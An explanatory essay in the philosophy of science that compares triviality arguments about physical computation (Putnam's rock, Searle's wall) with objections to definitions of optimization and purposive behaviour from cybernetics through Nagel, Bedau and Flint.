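# Does every physical system compute everything and optimize something? Triviality arguments about computation and optimization compared

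## What it means to say that a system computes or optimizes

A triviality argument attacks a definition by showing that nearly every system satisfies it for nearly every description, so we learn nothing about a particular system by applying the definition to it. In the best-known examples, published between 1988 and 1992, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any physical object runs almost any program, on a common understanding of what running a program requires. Definitions of optimization, which is roughly the steering of some part of the world toward a particular kind of outcome, face a similar objection. Whatever a system ends up doing, a critic can say that it was optimizing for that outcome.

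The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock whose temperature rises in the morning sun from T to T+1, T+2 and then T+3. An observer who writes 0 for T and T+2, and 1 for T+1 and T+3, gets the string 0101. A NOT gate whose output is fed back as its input produces the same string, so by this reasoning the rock has carried out the gate's computation. Another observer waits until the rock stops warming, notes the temperature and concludes that the rock was optimizing for it. Neither observer has misreported anything, but both seem to have cheated, and we need to define some terms to explain where.

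### Matching a system to an automaton

A system's physical state is its complete physical condition at a moment. For the rock, that includes the position and motion of every particle. The state space is the set of all states the system could be in, and a trajectory is the path the system takes through that space over time. The simplest formal machine in this debate is the finite-state automaton (FSA). In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, David Chalmers (1996) specifies an FSA by a list of formal states S₁, ..., Sₙ and a rule that gives, for each state, the state that must follow. The states have no internal structure, and in the simplest version the automaton takes no input.

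Implementation is the relation between a physical system and an abstract computation that the system carries out. A state map is a function from the system's physical states to formal states. For example, an automaton with two states, 0 and 1, can have a rule that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. A push-button light switch matches this automaton well if each press counts as one step. If the state map assigns 0 to "contacts open" and 1 to "contacts closed", every press moves the switch from a 0 state to a 1 state or back again.

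One of the earliest accounts of implementation requires nothing beyond such a map. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to papers that Putnam published in the 1960s; Peter Godfrey-Smith later named it the simple mapping account. Under this account a physical system P implements a computation M if and only if two clauses hold:

1. There is a state map f from the physical states of P to the formal states of M.
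2. Whenever P is in a state p with f(p) = m, and the rule of M takes m to m′, P goes into a state p′ with f(p′) = m′.

A physical system typically has far more states than the automaton it is mapped to. Even the contacts of a light switch can sit in a continuum of positions, while the automaton has two states. The usual remedy is coarse-graining, which groups detailed physical states into cells and treats each cell as a single state. André Curtis-Trudel's *Computation in Context* includes this grouping in the first clause, so that f assigns formal states to types of microphysical state. This is usually uncontroversial for the switch, where the positions within a cell resemble one another and have the same effect on the lamp. For the rock, "temperature T" already covers an enormous number of molecular arrangements, and the 0101 reading then groups T with T+2 but excludes T+1, which lies between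 them. That looks arbitrary, but the simple mapping account doesn't rule it out.

Clause 2 concerns only what the system does during the period in question, and a steadily warming rock never returns to an earlier temperature, so we can give its four readings whatever labels an automaton requires. A two-state automaton without inputs can follow only four rules. If we label the readings 0101, the rock follows the rule "switch"; 0000 gives "stay put", 1000 gives "always go to 0", and 0111 gives "always go to 1". The rock therefore implements every such automaton in one morning. Putnam's proof extends the result to inputless automata of any size.

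Relabelling also comes up in engineering. Curtis-Trudel describes a circuit that outputs 5 volts when both of its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. The circuit computes AND if 5 volts represents 1 and 0 volts represents 0, but it computes OR if that assignment is reversed. Engineers today usually treat the high voltage as 1, though some early electronic computers used the reverse assignment.

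### Targets, basins and baselines

Unlike computation, which has the simple mapping account, optimization has no minimal definition that everyone starts from. According to *Defining optimization*, a research statement from agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), no formal definition has gained acceptance, and people tend to feel they know an optimizing system when they see one.

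In Flint's *The ground of optimization*, a system optimizes if it tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, even when disturbed along the way. The larger set is called the basin of attraction, a term from dynamical systems. The Santa Fe Institute's *When is a basin of attraction like an octopus?* (2021) describes a basin as the set of all starting points that lead to the same final state, and gives the example of a swinging pendulum, which ends at its lowest point wherever it begins.

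Flint illustrates the definition with a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an estimate in the direction that reduces its error. The program still reaches the same answer if someone overwrites the estimate while it is running. Colliding billiard balls do not recover in this way, because moving one of them is likely to change the arrangement in which they come to rest quite a lot. The word "small" in the definition excludes further cases. A rock on a beach tends to stay in one piece, but it starts and ends in the same set of configurations rather than moving into a smaller one. The universe as a whole drifts toward maximum disorder, but nearly all possible configurations are disordered, so Flint concludes that the universe is at best an extremely weak optimizing system.

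Another approach measures a system's success by comparing the result with a baseline distribution of outcomes. According to Flint, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that optimization has occurred when part of the world ends up in a configuration that ranks high in an agent's preferences and was unlikely to arise spontaneously. Yudkowsky expressed the amount of optimization in bits.

Both approaches depend on coarse-graining as much as state maps do, because the size or improbability of a target depends on where we draw the cells. Suppose the baseline for the rock's noon temperature spreads evenly over 50 degrees. A target one degree wide then has a probability of 1 in 50, and a target a thousandth of a degree wide has a probability of 1 in 50,000. If an observer picks the target after seeing where the system went (a post-hoc target), he can draw the cell tightly around the thermometer's reading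 and make the rock's success look as impressive as he likes.

The remark that the rock optimizes for its final temperature can mean two things. Under a steady sun, a cold rock warms and a hot one cools until the heat gained equals the heat lost, so a wide basin of starting temperatures leads to a small target range of final ones. By Flint's definition the rock is therefore an optimizer, as is a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. *Defining optimization* accepts that systems that settle in this way are optimizers, though not very interesting ones. But someone might instead mean that the rock was optimizing for 31.4 degrees at 12:07 because that was its temperature then. An observer could have made a correct claim of this form whatever the thermometer read.

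### "Some description" and "every description"

Definitions of computation and of optimization share a form. A system implements an automaton if there exists a state map that meets certain conditions, and a system optimizes if there exists a target that meets certain conditions. Existence is cheap when the conditions are weak. How much harm follows depends on which of these theses the weak conditions let in:

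- For every system there is some description that it satisfies.
- Every system satisfies every description.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle argues that every object is a digital computer under some description, and that for any program, some sufficiently complex object implements it under some description. On this view, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the day, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program. Strictly, the claim about programs requires only that each program have some suitable wall. Searle then makes the stronger claim that a big enough wall would implement any program, including any that the brain implements.

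Philosophers call the thesis that every physical system performs some computation limited pancomputationalism, and the thesis that every physical system performs every computation unlimited pancomputationalism. The limited thesis may well be harmless, just as scales are still useful even though every ordinary object has a mass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Chalmers and Matthias Scheutz, who both wrote detailed replies to the unlimited thesis, endorse the limited one. But if hurricanes compute in the same sense as laptops, the claim that cognition is computation is less of a discovery than it sounded. Defenders answer that the explanation comes from which computation a system performs, and that a rock and a laptop perform very different ones.

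That answer works as long as there is a fact about which computation a system performs, but the unlimited thesis implies that there is no such fact. *Implementation, individuation, and triviality in computational theories* therefore distinguishes trivializing the implementation relation from trivializing the individuation conditions, which make one computation different from another.

Curtis-Trudel describes what would be lost if the triviality arguments about computation succeeded. Whether a system computes would hardly be an empirical question, since a philosopher could answer it just by reflecting on how many microphysical states the system has. Knowing that a robot implements a certain pathfinding algorithm would not help anyone predict its route, because the robot would also implement algorithms that choose other routes, and some algorithm would fit whatever route it took. Computational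 explanations would also be weaker. Suppose a laptop takes time proportional to n² to sort a list of n digits. The reason might be that it runs selection sort rather than mergesort, which would take time proportional to only n log n. But if the laptop also implements mergesort, we can no longer explain its slower time by saying that it runs one algorithm rather than the other.

Curtis-Trudel argues that the unlimited thesis need not be fatal. He borrows an example from the logician Gottlob Frege, in which the number of a pile of playing cards is fifty-two if we count cards and one if we count packs, which does no harm to arithmetic. Likewise, once an engineer has fixed a labelling of voltages, whether a circuit computes AND is an ordinary empirical question. This seems right, but the answer then depends heavily on the choice of labelling. No engineer chose a labelling for brains, so Curtis-Trudel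 relies on behavioural data and known neural structure to narrow the options, and lets convenience settle some of what remains.

Critics of definitions of optimization usually object that every system optimizes for something, namely whatever it ended up doing. This claim is weaker than Putnam's because it does not imply that every system optimizes for everything. If a system has n possible outcomes, 2ⁿ sets of outcomes might serve as its target, and the actual outcome belongs to exactly half of them. A rock that stops at 31 degrees, for example, has missed every target that excludes 31 degrees. Critics can reach the stronger conclusion only if they may also reinterpret the outcomes, so that 31 degrees counts as, say, a won game of chess, and their objection is then the same as Putnam's.

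Even the weaker claim is a problem here, because a target chosen after the fact only restates what happened. Saying that the rock "optimized for" 31.4 degrees at 12:07 doesn't support any prediction about a rock that starts out hotter or spends ten minutes under a cloud, whereas the claim about the basin does support predictions of this kind. *Defining optimization* compares the trivial target to the familiar observation that any sequence of choices maximizes some utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes). It treats the problem as minor, but as one that a good definition has to resolve.

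### What depends on the definitions

Many cognitive scientists believe that the brain implements some automaton and that this makes intelligent behaviour possible. Chalmers presents the ambitions of artificial intelligence as resting on computational sufficiency, the related thesis that there is a class of automata such that anything implementing one of them has a mind. If a rock implements every automaton, we must either accept that the rock has a mind or give up computational sufficiency. Searle wanted to know how the brain produces mental phenomena, and he objected that calling the brain a digital computer doesn't help explain this if the stomach, the solar system and the state of Kansas are digital computers in the same sense.

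Researchers on optimization want a definition that separates systems that optimize from those that don't. *Defining optimization* argues that this matters because the danger of powerful AI systems comes from their ability to strongly optimize their environment. A usable definition might also give the strength, robustness and target of the optimization. Flint wants a category broader than goal-directed agents. It includes a tree, which will grow a new trunk if someone cuts it off at the base, but excludes a neural network that only identifies faces in images. A definition that also included the billiard balls, simply because they came to rest where they did, would not separate systems in this way.

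## Early definitions of purposive behaviour and their counterexamples, 1943 to 1977

A definition of goal-directed behaviour faced a triviality objection in 1950, nearly four decades before Putnam published his proof about automata. The definition came from the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

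### Purpose as feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, wanted to define purpose without looking inside the object. They considered only the changes an object produces in its surroundings and how those changes relate to outside events that affect the object. They called behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for it, so a thrown stone's flight is not active. They called active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event.

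Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) rejected the view that all machines are purposeful. Designers build a roulette wheel to have no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement is not directed towards a particular final condition. A gun can also serve a purpose, but pursuing a goal is not part of how it works, since a person can fire it at random. They considered a torpedo that seeks its target to be purposeful in itself.

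The three men admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, even "operationally largely meaningless", but kept the concept because they found it useful. They defended it with the example of voluntary action. Someone who lifts a glass of water chooses to drink but does not choose which muscles to contract, so they held that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact and not a matter of interpretation. That may be true of people, but it doesn't help much with machines, and an observer who ignores internal structure has no access to physiological facts.

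Rosenblueth and colleagues were more exact about negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. Their example is a machine that steers toward a moving light. If it corrects too strongly, it swings past the light, receives a still stronger signal to turn back, and may oscillate more and more widely until it misses. They compared this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing further and further as they bring a glass to their mouths. They reserved "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. A frog's strike at a fly is too fast for any correction on the way, so they classed such behaviour as purposeful but not teleological.

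### Taylor's objection

The philosopher Richard Taylor replied that these criteria let almost anything count as purposeful. Anything that stops moving does so at some place and time, and so reaches a definite correlation with other things. A clock whose spring runs down at midnight reaches one with midnight, and a bullet fired at random reaches one with the fence post it hits. The requirement that behaviour be active excludes neither case, since the clock has its own spring and the gun its own powder. If "may be interpreted" means only that somebody could describe the outcome as a goal after the fact, then the clock and the gun, which the 1943 paper gave as examples of purposelessness, count as purposeful.

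In October 1950, *Philosophy of Science* printed Taylor's objection, Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, and Taylor's rejoinder in a single issue. The reply complained that there was "little, if anything, in our paper to which he does not emphatically object". Taylor objected, among other things, to their use of the word "correlation" and their statement that a system may reach a final condition. Cziko, in *The Things We Do*, quotes an example from the reply in which a car follows a man along a road. Rosenblueth and Wiener saw no important difference, for analysing the car's behaviour, between a human driver and a mechanism that steers by its own sensors.

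The car example is persuasive because we imagine the man dodging and the car turning after him. The bullet would not have turned if someone had moved the fence post. But this difference concerns what would have happened, whereas the 1943 definition of purpose mentions only the final condition the object reaches. Taylor's objection therefore succeeds against the definition of purpose but is much weaker against the account of feedback. In *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution*, Falk later defended negative feedback against Taylor as an explanation of what purposiveness is. Even with feedback, an observer still has to say which final state is the purpose, because Rosenblueth and colleagues measured the error from "the final state interpreted as the purpose".

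### Directive correlation

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology*, also published in 1950, made the question of what would have happened part of the definition. Sommerhoff wanted to know how "blind, stupid" atoms could obey the laws of physics and still take part in activities that look purposeful, in words that the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby copied into his journal in 1952, now on ashby.info. His answer was a relation that he named directive correlation. A house with a thermostat set to 20 degrees illustrates it:

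1. Choose an outcome at some later time, such as the room being at 20 degrees this evening.
2. Choose an earlier circumstance that could have been different, such as the temperature outdoors this afternoon.
3. Check that this circumstance affects both the surroundings and the system's response. Colder air makes the house lose heat faster, and through the thermostat it also makes the furnace run for longer.
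4. Check that, across a range of values for the circumstance, the response always matches the surroundings in the way the outcome requires, and that mismatched pairs would not produce the outcome.

Suppose the house loses 0.2 kilowatts for every degree of difference between indoors and outdoors. With the room at 20 degrees, it loses 2 kilowatts when the temperature outside is 10 degrees and 5 kilowatts when it is −5. A furnace that averages 2 kilowatts on the mild day and 5 on the cold one keeps the room at 20 on both. If it stayed at 2 kilowatts on the cold day, the room would eventually fall to 5 degrees. The furnace's output is directively correlated with the heat loss because it varies with the loss in the way needed to keep the room at 20.

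This rules out Taylor's cases. A slightly stronger gust would have carried the bullet past the fence post, and nothing about the bullet would have changed to compensate. A slightly weaker spring would have stopped the clock before midnight. An observer can still name any outcome he likes, but most will fail step 4. Flint's more recent requirement that an optimizing system reach its target despite disturbances is similar.

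A marble in a bowl is harder to exclude from Sommerhoff's definition. A puff of air that pushes the marble further up the side also strengthens the pull back toward the bottom, and the marble ends up at the bottom with or without the puff. Whether it satisfies the definition depends on whether its displacement and the pull on it are separate quantities that happen to match or the same quantity described in two ways.

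### The marble in the bowl

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, worked on this problem in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and again in his 1977 lectures "Teleology Revisited". Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, sets out Nagel's conditions and a series of attempts to repair them. Two of the conditions describe behaviour:

- **Plasticity:** the system can reach the goal state by different paths or from different starting points.
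- **Persistence:** within limits, the system adjusts its behaviour when something inside or outside it threatens to prevent the goal state.

Nagel's standard example is the system that keeps the water content of a mammal's blood at about 90 percent. If the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles change how fast they release water into it.

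The marble meets both conditions. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side of the bowl, and it returns there if someone nudges it. A pendulum that friction brings to rest also meets them. Nagel conceded that persistence and plasticity occur in "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored". Suppes's *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* likewise compares the search for stability results in mechanics to arguments about the goal of persistence in biology.

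Taylor's objection does not apply here, because anyone can name the bottom of the bowl as the marble's goal before releasing it and make correct predictions from that. The definition admits too many systems but gives each only a few goals, so it resembles limited pancomputationalism more than unlimited pancomputationalism.

One response is to accept the result. Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, claimed that any isolated system will develop "organisms" adapted to their "environments" if its laws do not change and its present state fixes its next state. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* reproduces the core of the argument. Systems in general go to equilibrium, and most of a system's states are not equilibria, so a system on its way to equilibrium passes from a larger number of states to a smaller number. It leaves some states and stays in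 others, which Ashby regarded as selection in a "purely objective sense".

Ashby concluded that every machine selects, contrary to the saying that no machine can select. He granted that a pendulum hanging straight down is a dull equilibrium, but he expected much more interesting ones in large, complex systems, where some parts would persist despite disturbances from the rest. On this view, the appearance of life on Earth was inevitable and needs no special explanation. He was stricter about the term "self-organization". Shalizi explains in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* that Ashby identified a system's organization with the rule that governs its changes of state and denied that a system can change its own rule.

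Shalizi objects that chaotic Hamiltonian systems do not go to equilibrium. Hamiltonian systems are those of frictionless mechanics. As one evolves, any set of its possible states keeps the same volume, so a large set of starting states cannot shrink into a small set of final ones. This is a problem for Ashby because physicists normally treat an isolated system, described down to its last particle, as Hamiltonian. The marble settles only because friction passes its energy to the molecules of the bowl and the air. The system is isolated only if it includes those molecules, and then its detailed states never converge. Ashby's selection appears only when we coarse-grain, tracking the marble's position and ignoring the molecules.

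Nagel was unwilling to accept this result. He reasoned that if nearly every process were goal-directed, the concept would distinguish nothing and we could do without it. Bedau rejects the suggestion that a persistent and plastic system is goal-directed only if people take an interest in its goal state. He argues that undiscovered organisms have goals that interest nobody, and that caring where a marble ends up does not give the marble a goal.

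### Independence and the shattered bowl

Nagel therefore added Sommerhoff's condition that the variables governing the system must be independent. Within certain limits, the value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible with any values of the others at that moment.

This seems to separate the marble from the thermostat. Suppose a 10-gram marble sits in a round bowl with a radius of 10 centimetres. When the marble is 1 centimetre from the centre, gravity pulls it back along the surface with a force of about 0.01 newtons, and at 2 centimetres the force is about 0.02 newtons. In that bowl, the marble's position determines the force. When a room is at 15 degrees, however, the furnace can be on or off, as cutting the thermostat's wire would show. The furnace and the room are separate things that the thermostat connects. Chalmers later used separateness to argue against trivial computation,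 by requiring a separate physical part for each component of an automaton's state.

In *Teleology* (1976), Andrew Woodfield pointed out that the independence condition, applied strictly, excludes the systems it was meant to include. When a thermostat is working, the furnace's output is not independent of the disturbance, because the thermostat adjusts the output in response to it.

Nagel answered in 1977 that the condition should ignore any dependence that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a device with two weighted arms that spin with a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and reduce the supply of steam. With the governor disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the connection between the two comes from the way the machine is assembled and not from a law of nature.

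Bedau objects that the same holds for the bowl. If someone shatters it or slices off its sides, nothing pushes the marble back, so the balance between disturbance and response depended on the structure of that system too. Nagel could answer that the governor's arms still exist after he disconnects them and can take any position, whereas smashing the bowl abolishes the restoring force. But the objection also works with an intact bowl. In a bowl of half the radius, the force on a marble displaced by 1 centimetre is about twice as strong, so the laws of nature alone don't fix which force goes with which displacement. They fix it only if we take the bowl's shape as given, and if we take the governor's linkage as given, they fix the spread of the arms as well. Nagel's condition needs a principled way to decide what counts as given, and the distinction between laws and structure doesn't supply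 one.

Bedau's survey finds similar problems with other repairs. One requires two independent restoring forces, as in the kidneys and muscles, but a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet also has two, gravity and magnetism. Requiring the forces to coordinate with each other excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, since each responds separately to the water in the blood. Another repair requires a complicated causal route from disturbance to response. Bedau imagines a pendulum on a rubber band whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. This pendulum meets the requirement but is no more goal-directed than an ordinary one.

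Bedau concludes that the marble is not goal-directed because its movements play no part in anything's good. If an animal had a marble and bowl as an organ of balance, the marble would roll exactly as before, but its movements would belong to a goal-directed system. If he is right, no condition on a system's causal dynamics can suffice for goal-directedness. But his proposal needs an account of which things have interests. He thinks that water is good for a plant but not for the vortex in a draining bathtub, and he leaves it to a theory of value to explain why. Flint's definition avoids that question but admits much of what Nagel wanted to exclude.

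## The arguments of Putnam and Searle, 1988 to 1992

Nagel's marble had only a few possible goals, but if the arguments about computation are right, a single object runs every program. In 1978, a year after Nagel's lectures, the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss reportedly raised the example of a pail of water. So much happens among the water's molecules that their activity might, briefly and by chance, match the steps of any program, including whatever program a human brain runs. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* (Schweizer 2019) cites a 1981 paper by William Lycan as the published report of the example.

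Hinckfuss's pail depends on luck, so a defender of computational theories of mind can reply that such a coincidence has probably never happened. Putnam's argument avoids this reply because it doesn't rely on coincidence. He was attacking functionalism, which holds that what makes something a mental state is its role, meaning its causes, its effects, and its interactions with other mental states. The computational version of functionalism, which Putnam had helped to found in the 1960s, uses an automaton to describe these roles.

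### Putnam's proof

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary open system "realizes", or implements, every finite-state automaton without inputs or outputs. An open system is one that outside influences can reach. Chalmers quotes the main steps, in which Putnam considers a system over seven minutes and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. The system can be a rock. Putnam calls its complete physical state at an instant its maximal state. The construction goes as follows:

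1. Divide the period from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals. Each interval includes its first instant but not its last, so every instant belongs to exactly one interval.
2. Collect all the maximal states that the rock passes through during the first minute and call this collection s₁. Do the same for the other minutes to get s₂ through s₇. Putnam calls these interval states, and each is a region of the rock's state space.
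3. Define a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆".
4. Choose the state map that assigns A to a and B to b.

The rock is in state a during the first minute, b during the second, a during the third, and so on. Under the map, this sequence becomes ABABABA, as the automaton's rule requires.

The same method works for any automaton without inputs. Suppose the rule takes A to B, B to C, and C back to B. If the automaton starts in A, its run is ABCBCBC, so we assign A to s₁, B to "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", and C to "s₃ or s₅ or s₇". For a longer run, we can divide the same seven minutes into 420 one-second intervals. The rock supplies only distinct states. We do all the calculating, because we have to work out the automaton's run before we can label the intervals to fit it.

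### What each premise does

The Principle of Noncyclical Behavior holds that an ordinary system is in different maximal states at different times. Putnam argues that this is because electromagnetic and gravitational radiation from natural clocks reaches every such system. Even a rock whose temperature stays constant all morning is therefore never in the same maximal state twice.

This premise keeps the interval states separate. If the rock were in the same maximal state at 12:00:30 and 12:01:30, that state would belong to both s₁ and s₂, and therefore to both a and b, so the map would have to assign it both A and B. Chalmers suggests that signals from several sources might sometimes cancel out and let a system repeat itself. He accepts the premise anyway, because it would still be a strong result if every system that never repeats itself implemented every automaton. A later argument about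 optimization uses noncyclical behaviour to construct a target that a system approaches at every moment.

Putnam defines a and b with disjunctions ("or" clauses) so that different physical states can count as the same formal state. He needs this because the automaton returns to A repeatedly, while the rock never returns to an earlier state. Some critics object that a is an unnatural state, since its members may have nothing in common except their place on Putnam's list. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection. He doubts that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could rule out states like a, and he thinks the distinction must be objective if having a mind is to be an objective matter.

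Chalmers also defends Putnam against the charge that his states vary with time. Putnam uses clock times only to pick out the states. Once identified, s₁ is a fixed region of state space, so the rock would be in s₁ on any day when its maximal state fell within that region.

So far the proof shows only that b follows a. Putnam also wanted to show that a causes b, so he used the Principle of Continuity, roughly the claim that electromagnetic and gravitational fields vary without sudden jumps. The fields just inside the rock's surface must then match those just outside it. Suppose we know that the rock was in a at 12:00:30 and what the conditions at its boundary were at that instant. Many maximal states belong to a, but only one should fit those boundary conditions, because the signals from the natural clocks are always changing. Putnam imagines a mathematically omniscient being who works out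 which maximal state it was, then uses the laws of nature and the boundary conditions at later times to calculate that the rock will be in b during the next minute.

This is the weakest step in the proof. The being needs to know what will reach the rock from outside during the next minute, and Chalmers later argued that using this information is illegitimate. Putnam anticipated a different objection about causation. On David Lewis's analysis, a causes b only if the system would not have gone into b without first being in a. Putnam replied that this analysis depends on how similar other possible worlds are to ours, and that similarity between worlds is vaguer than the notion he was trying to explain. Even if this complaint about Lewis is fair, it doesn't show that a rock in state a would still go into b if the weather were slightly different.

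Even if we accept the whole proof, it implies that rocks have minds only if we also accept computational sufficiency, the thesis that implementing the right computation is enough for having a mind. Schweizer asks us to suppose that cognitive scientists have found the formal architecture that the brain implements, and that a bucket of water also implements it under the simple mapping account. Nothing absurd follows without computational sufficiency. Schweizer rejects that thesis and keeps the simple mapping account, whereas most defenders of computational theories of mind keep the thesis and add conditions to the account. He points out that biologists have no tidy sufficient condition for when a collection of cells counts as a brain, and he sees no reason to expect one for minds. On his view, computational theories should explain capacities such as using language and planning, which a bucket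 of water doesn't have.

This answers the bucket example and fits ordinary scientific practice well. But it gives up the functionalist claim that Putnam was attacking, which is that having the right organization is what makes something a mind.

### Automata with inputs and outputs

Programs usually take inputs, such as keystrokes, and produce outputs, such as letters on a screen. Putnam did not claim that a rock implements automata of this kind. He accepted that our purposes restrict what counts as an input or an output, so we can't label these as freely as internal states. He therefore claimed only that a physical system with the right input-output behaviour realizes such an automaton, whatever happens inside it.

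The push-button light switch can illustrate this second result. Suppose that at the end of each minute someone either presses the button or leaves it alone, and that the lamp is on after an odd number of presses. Compare the switch with an automaton that counts presses in fours. Its states are 0, 1, 2 and 3, each press moves it to the next state, a press in state 3 returns it to 0, and it lights the lamp in states 1 and 3. No observer could distinguish the two by pressing buttons and watching lamps. Here is one six-minute run:

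| Interval state of the switch | Lamp | Input at the end of the minute | State of the four-counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | off | press | 0 |
| s₂ | on | press | 1 |
| s₃ | off | no press | 2 |
| s₄ | off | press | 2 |
| s₅ | on | press | 3 |
| s₆ | off | none yet | 0 |

The switch's contacts are open in both s₁ and s₃, so they don't distinguish a count of 0 from a count of 2. But the switch as a whole is never in the same maximal state twice, so Putnam can assign 0 to "s₁ or s₆", 1 to s₂, 2 to "s₃ or s₄", and 3 to s₅. Every change of state and every output then agrees with the counter's rule, so by this standard the switch counts to four, even though it has no part that does.

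Chalmers gives an example in which the internal difference is larger. One automaton outputs zero on every input. Another takes a number, exhaustively calculates whether it is prime, and outputs zero whatever the answer. If Putnam is right, a device that does nothing but output zero also realizes the automaton that tests for primes.

Putnam thought that this result reduces functionalism to behaviourism, the view that having a mental state is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. Functionalists had presented their view as an improvement because it also depends on what happens between input and output. Two people who give the same answers might arrive at them by different internal processes, and a functionalist can say that their mental states differ. Putnam's argument against this has three steps:

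1. According to functionalism, to have a given mental state is to realize the right automaton.
2. By the second result, any system that behaves as if it realized the automaton does realize it. The converse is also true, since a system that realizes the automaton must have its input-output behaviour.
3. Having the mental state is therefore equivalent to having the right dispositions to behave.

Putnam concluded that functionalism, "if it were correct, would imply behaviorism". The argument is valid, so a functionalist has to reject the second result or accept behaviourism. If functionalists accept behaviourism, their theory will have the problems it was supposed to avoid. For instance, a machine that looked up every reply in an enormous table would have the same mental states as a person who thought of the same replies.

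The two results together leave functionalists with a difficult choice. Godfrey-Smith, in *Online Papers*, describes triviality arguments as claiming that a functional description either applies trivially to any complex system or only describes behaviour. Functionalists who ignore inputs and outputs face the first problem, because every rock then has every functional organization. Including them excludes the rock but leads to the second problem. However, the difficulty of this choice depends on the second result, and the table shows a weakness in that result. The map covers only the presses that occurred, and Putnam's construction does not show that the same map would have worked if no one had pressed the button in the first minute.

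### Searle's wall

Searle presented his argument on 30 March 1990 in a presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association. According to *Why everything doesn't realize every computation* (Chrisley, 1994), a revised version became chapter 9 of Searle's book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). Philosophers often cite the argument together with Putnam's, as Shagrir does in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, but Searle's reasons were different, and he did not consider the claim that any object can run any program his main conclusion.

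Searle began with Alan Turing's description of a machine that rewrites 0s and 1s on a tape and moves the tape one square at a time. Someone who opens a home computer will find things that people can treat as 0s and 1s, such as voltage levels, but no actual 0s and 1s and probably no tape. Many other things could serve the same purpose. Searle cites Ned Block's description of logic gates that use cats, mice and cheese, and Zenon Pylyshyn's suggestion that a group of pigeons could be trained to peck as a Turing machine.

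Such examples delighted cognitive scientists because they suggested that the same program could run in a brain or in silicon. Searle thought the examples should have worried them. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel, but it has to produce a certain physical effect, so nobody says that you could make one out of pigeons. On the standard definition, a computer only has to be something to which we can assign 0s and 1s, and we can assign them to anything. Searle therefore concluded that his wall was running WordStar.

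Searle did not construct a map for the wall, say which pattern of molecular movements matched the program, or explain how to find it. Schweizer notes that Searle offered no further defence and that Jack Copeland supplied a proof in 1996. Copeland observed that the result was essentially an objection the mathematician Max Newman had made to Bertrand Russell in 1928. Russell had held that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that any collection with enough members can be arranged into any structure, so knowing only the structure would tell us little more than how many things there are.

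Putnam's first result would not fully support Searle's claim about the wall. WordStar takes keystrokes and displays text, and Putnam accepted that we can't assign inputs and outputs at will. His construction could at most match the wall to one recorded session, with the typing built into the sequence of internal states. Searle also needs a big enough wall, presumably because different molecules have to stand for different parts of the program, whereas Putnam's construction uses a succession of instants and would work even for a pebble.

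### Syntax and the observer

Searle conceded that a tighter definition of computation could probably prevent walls from running every program. It might require causal relations among program states, for example, or require that someone be able to program and control the mechanism. But he thought that such a definition would leave a deeper problem, which concerns syntax, meaning the formal properties of symbols apart from what they mean. His main argument can be put in four steps:

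1. The standard definition explains computation as the manipulation of symbols.
2. Physical features do not define what it is to be a symbol, or to be the same symbol as another.
3. People therefore assign computation to physical systems and do not discover it in them.
4. So nobody could discover that the brain is intrinsically a digital computer.

This argument doesn't depend on the wall. Searle agrees that scientists could discover that brains were the only objects in the universe with the structure of some program, but he denies that this would amount to discovering a computation. He compares computers to chairs. We might find natural objects shaped like chairs, but they would function as chairs only relative to people who used or regarded them as chairs. He therefore thinks the claim that the brain is a digital computer lacks a clear sense rather than being simply false.

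Searle doesn't give enough support for the move from step 2 to step 3. Physics has no definition of a predator, but foxes hunted rabbits before anyone classified them as predators. Under the simple mapping account, the existence of a suitable map doesn't depend on observers either. Observers become important when there are too many maps and someone has to choose one. A definition that left only a few maps would make observers much less important, so Searle's main conclusion may depend on the triviality claim more than he admitted.

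Searle considered describing computation in terms of discrete physical states and their transitions instead of symbols. He answered that a physical state is still computational only relative to a role or interpretation we assign it. This answer mostly restates his conclusion, and Chalmers later rejected the claim, arguing that whether a system implements a given automaton is an objective question.

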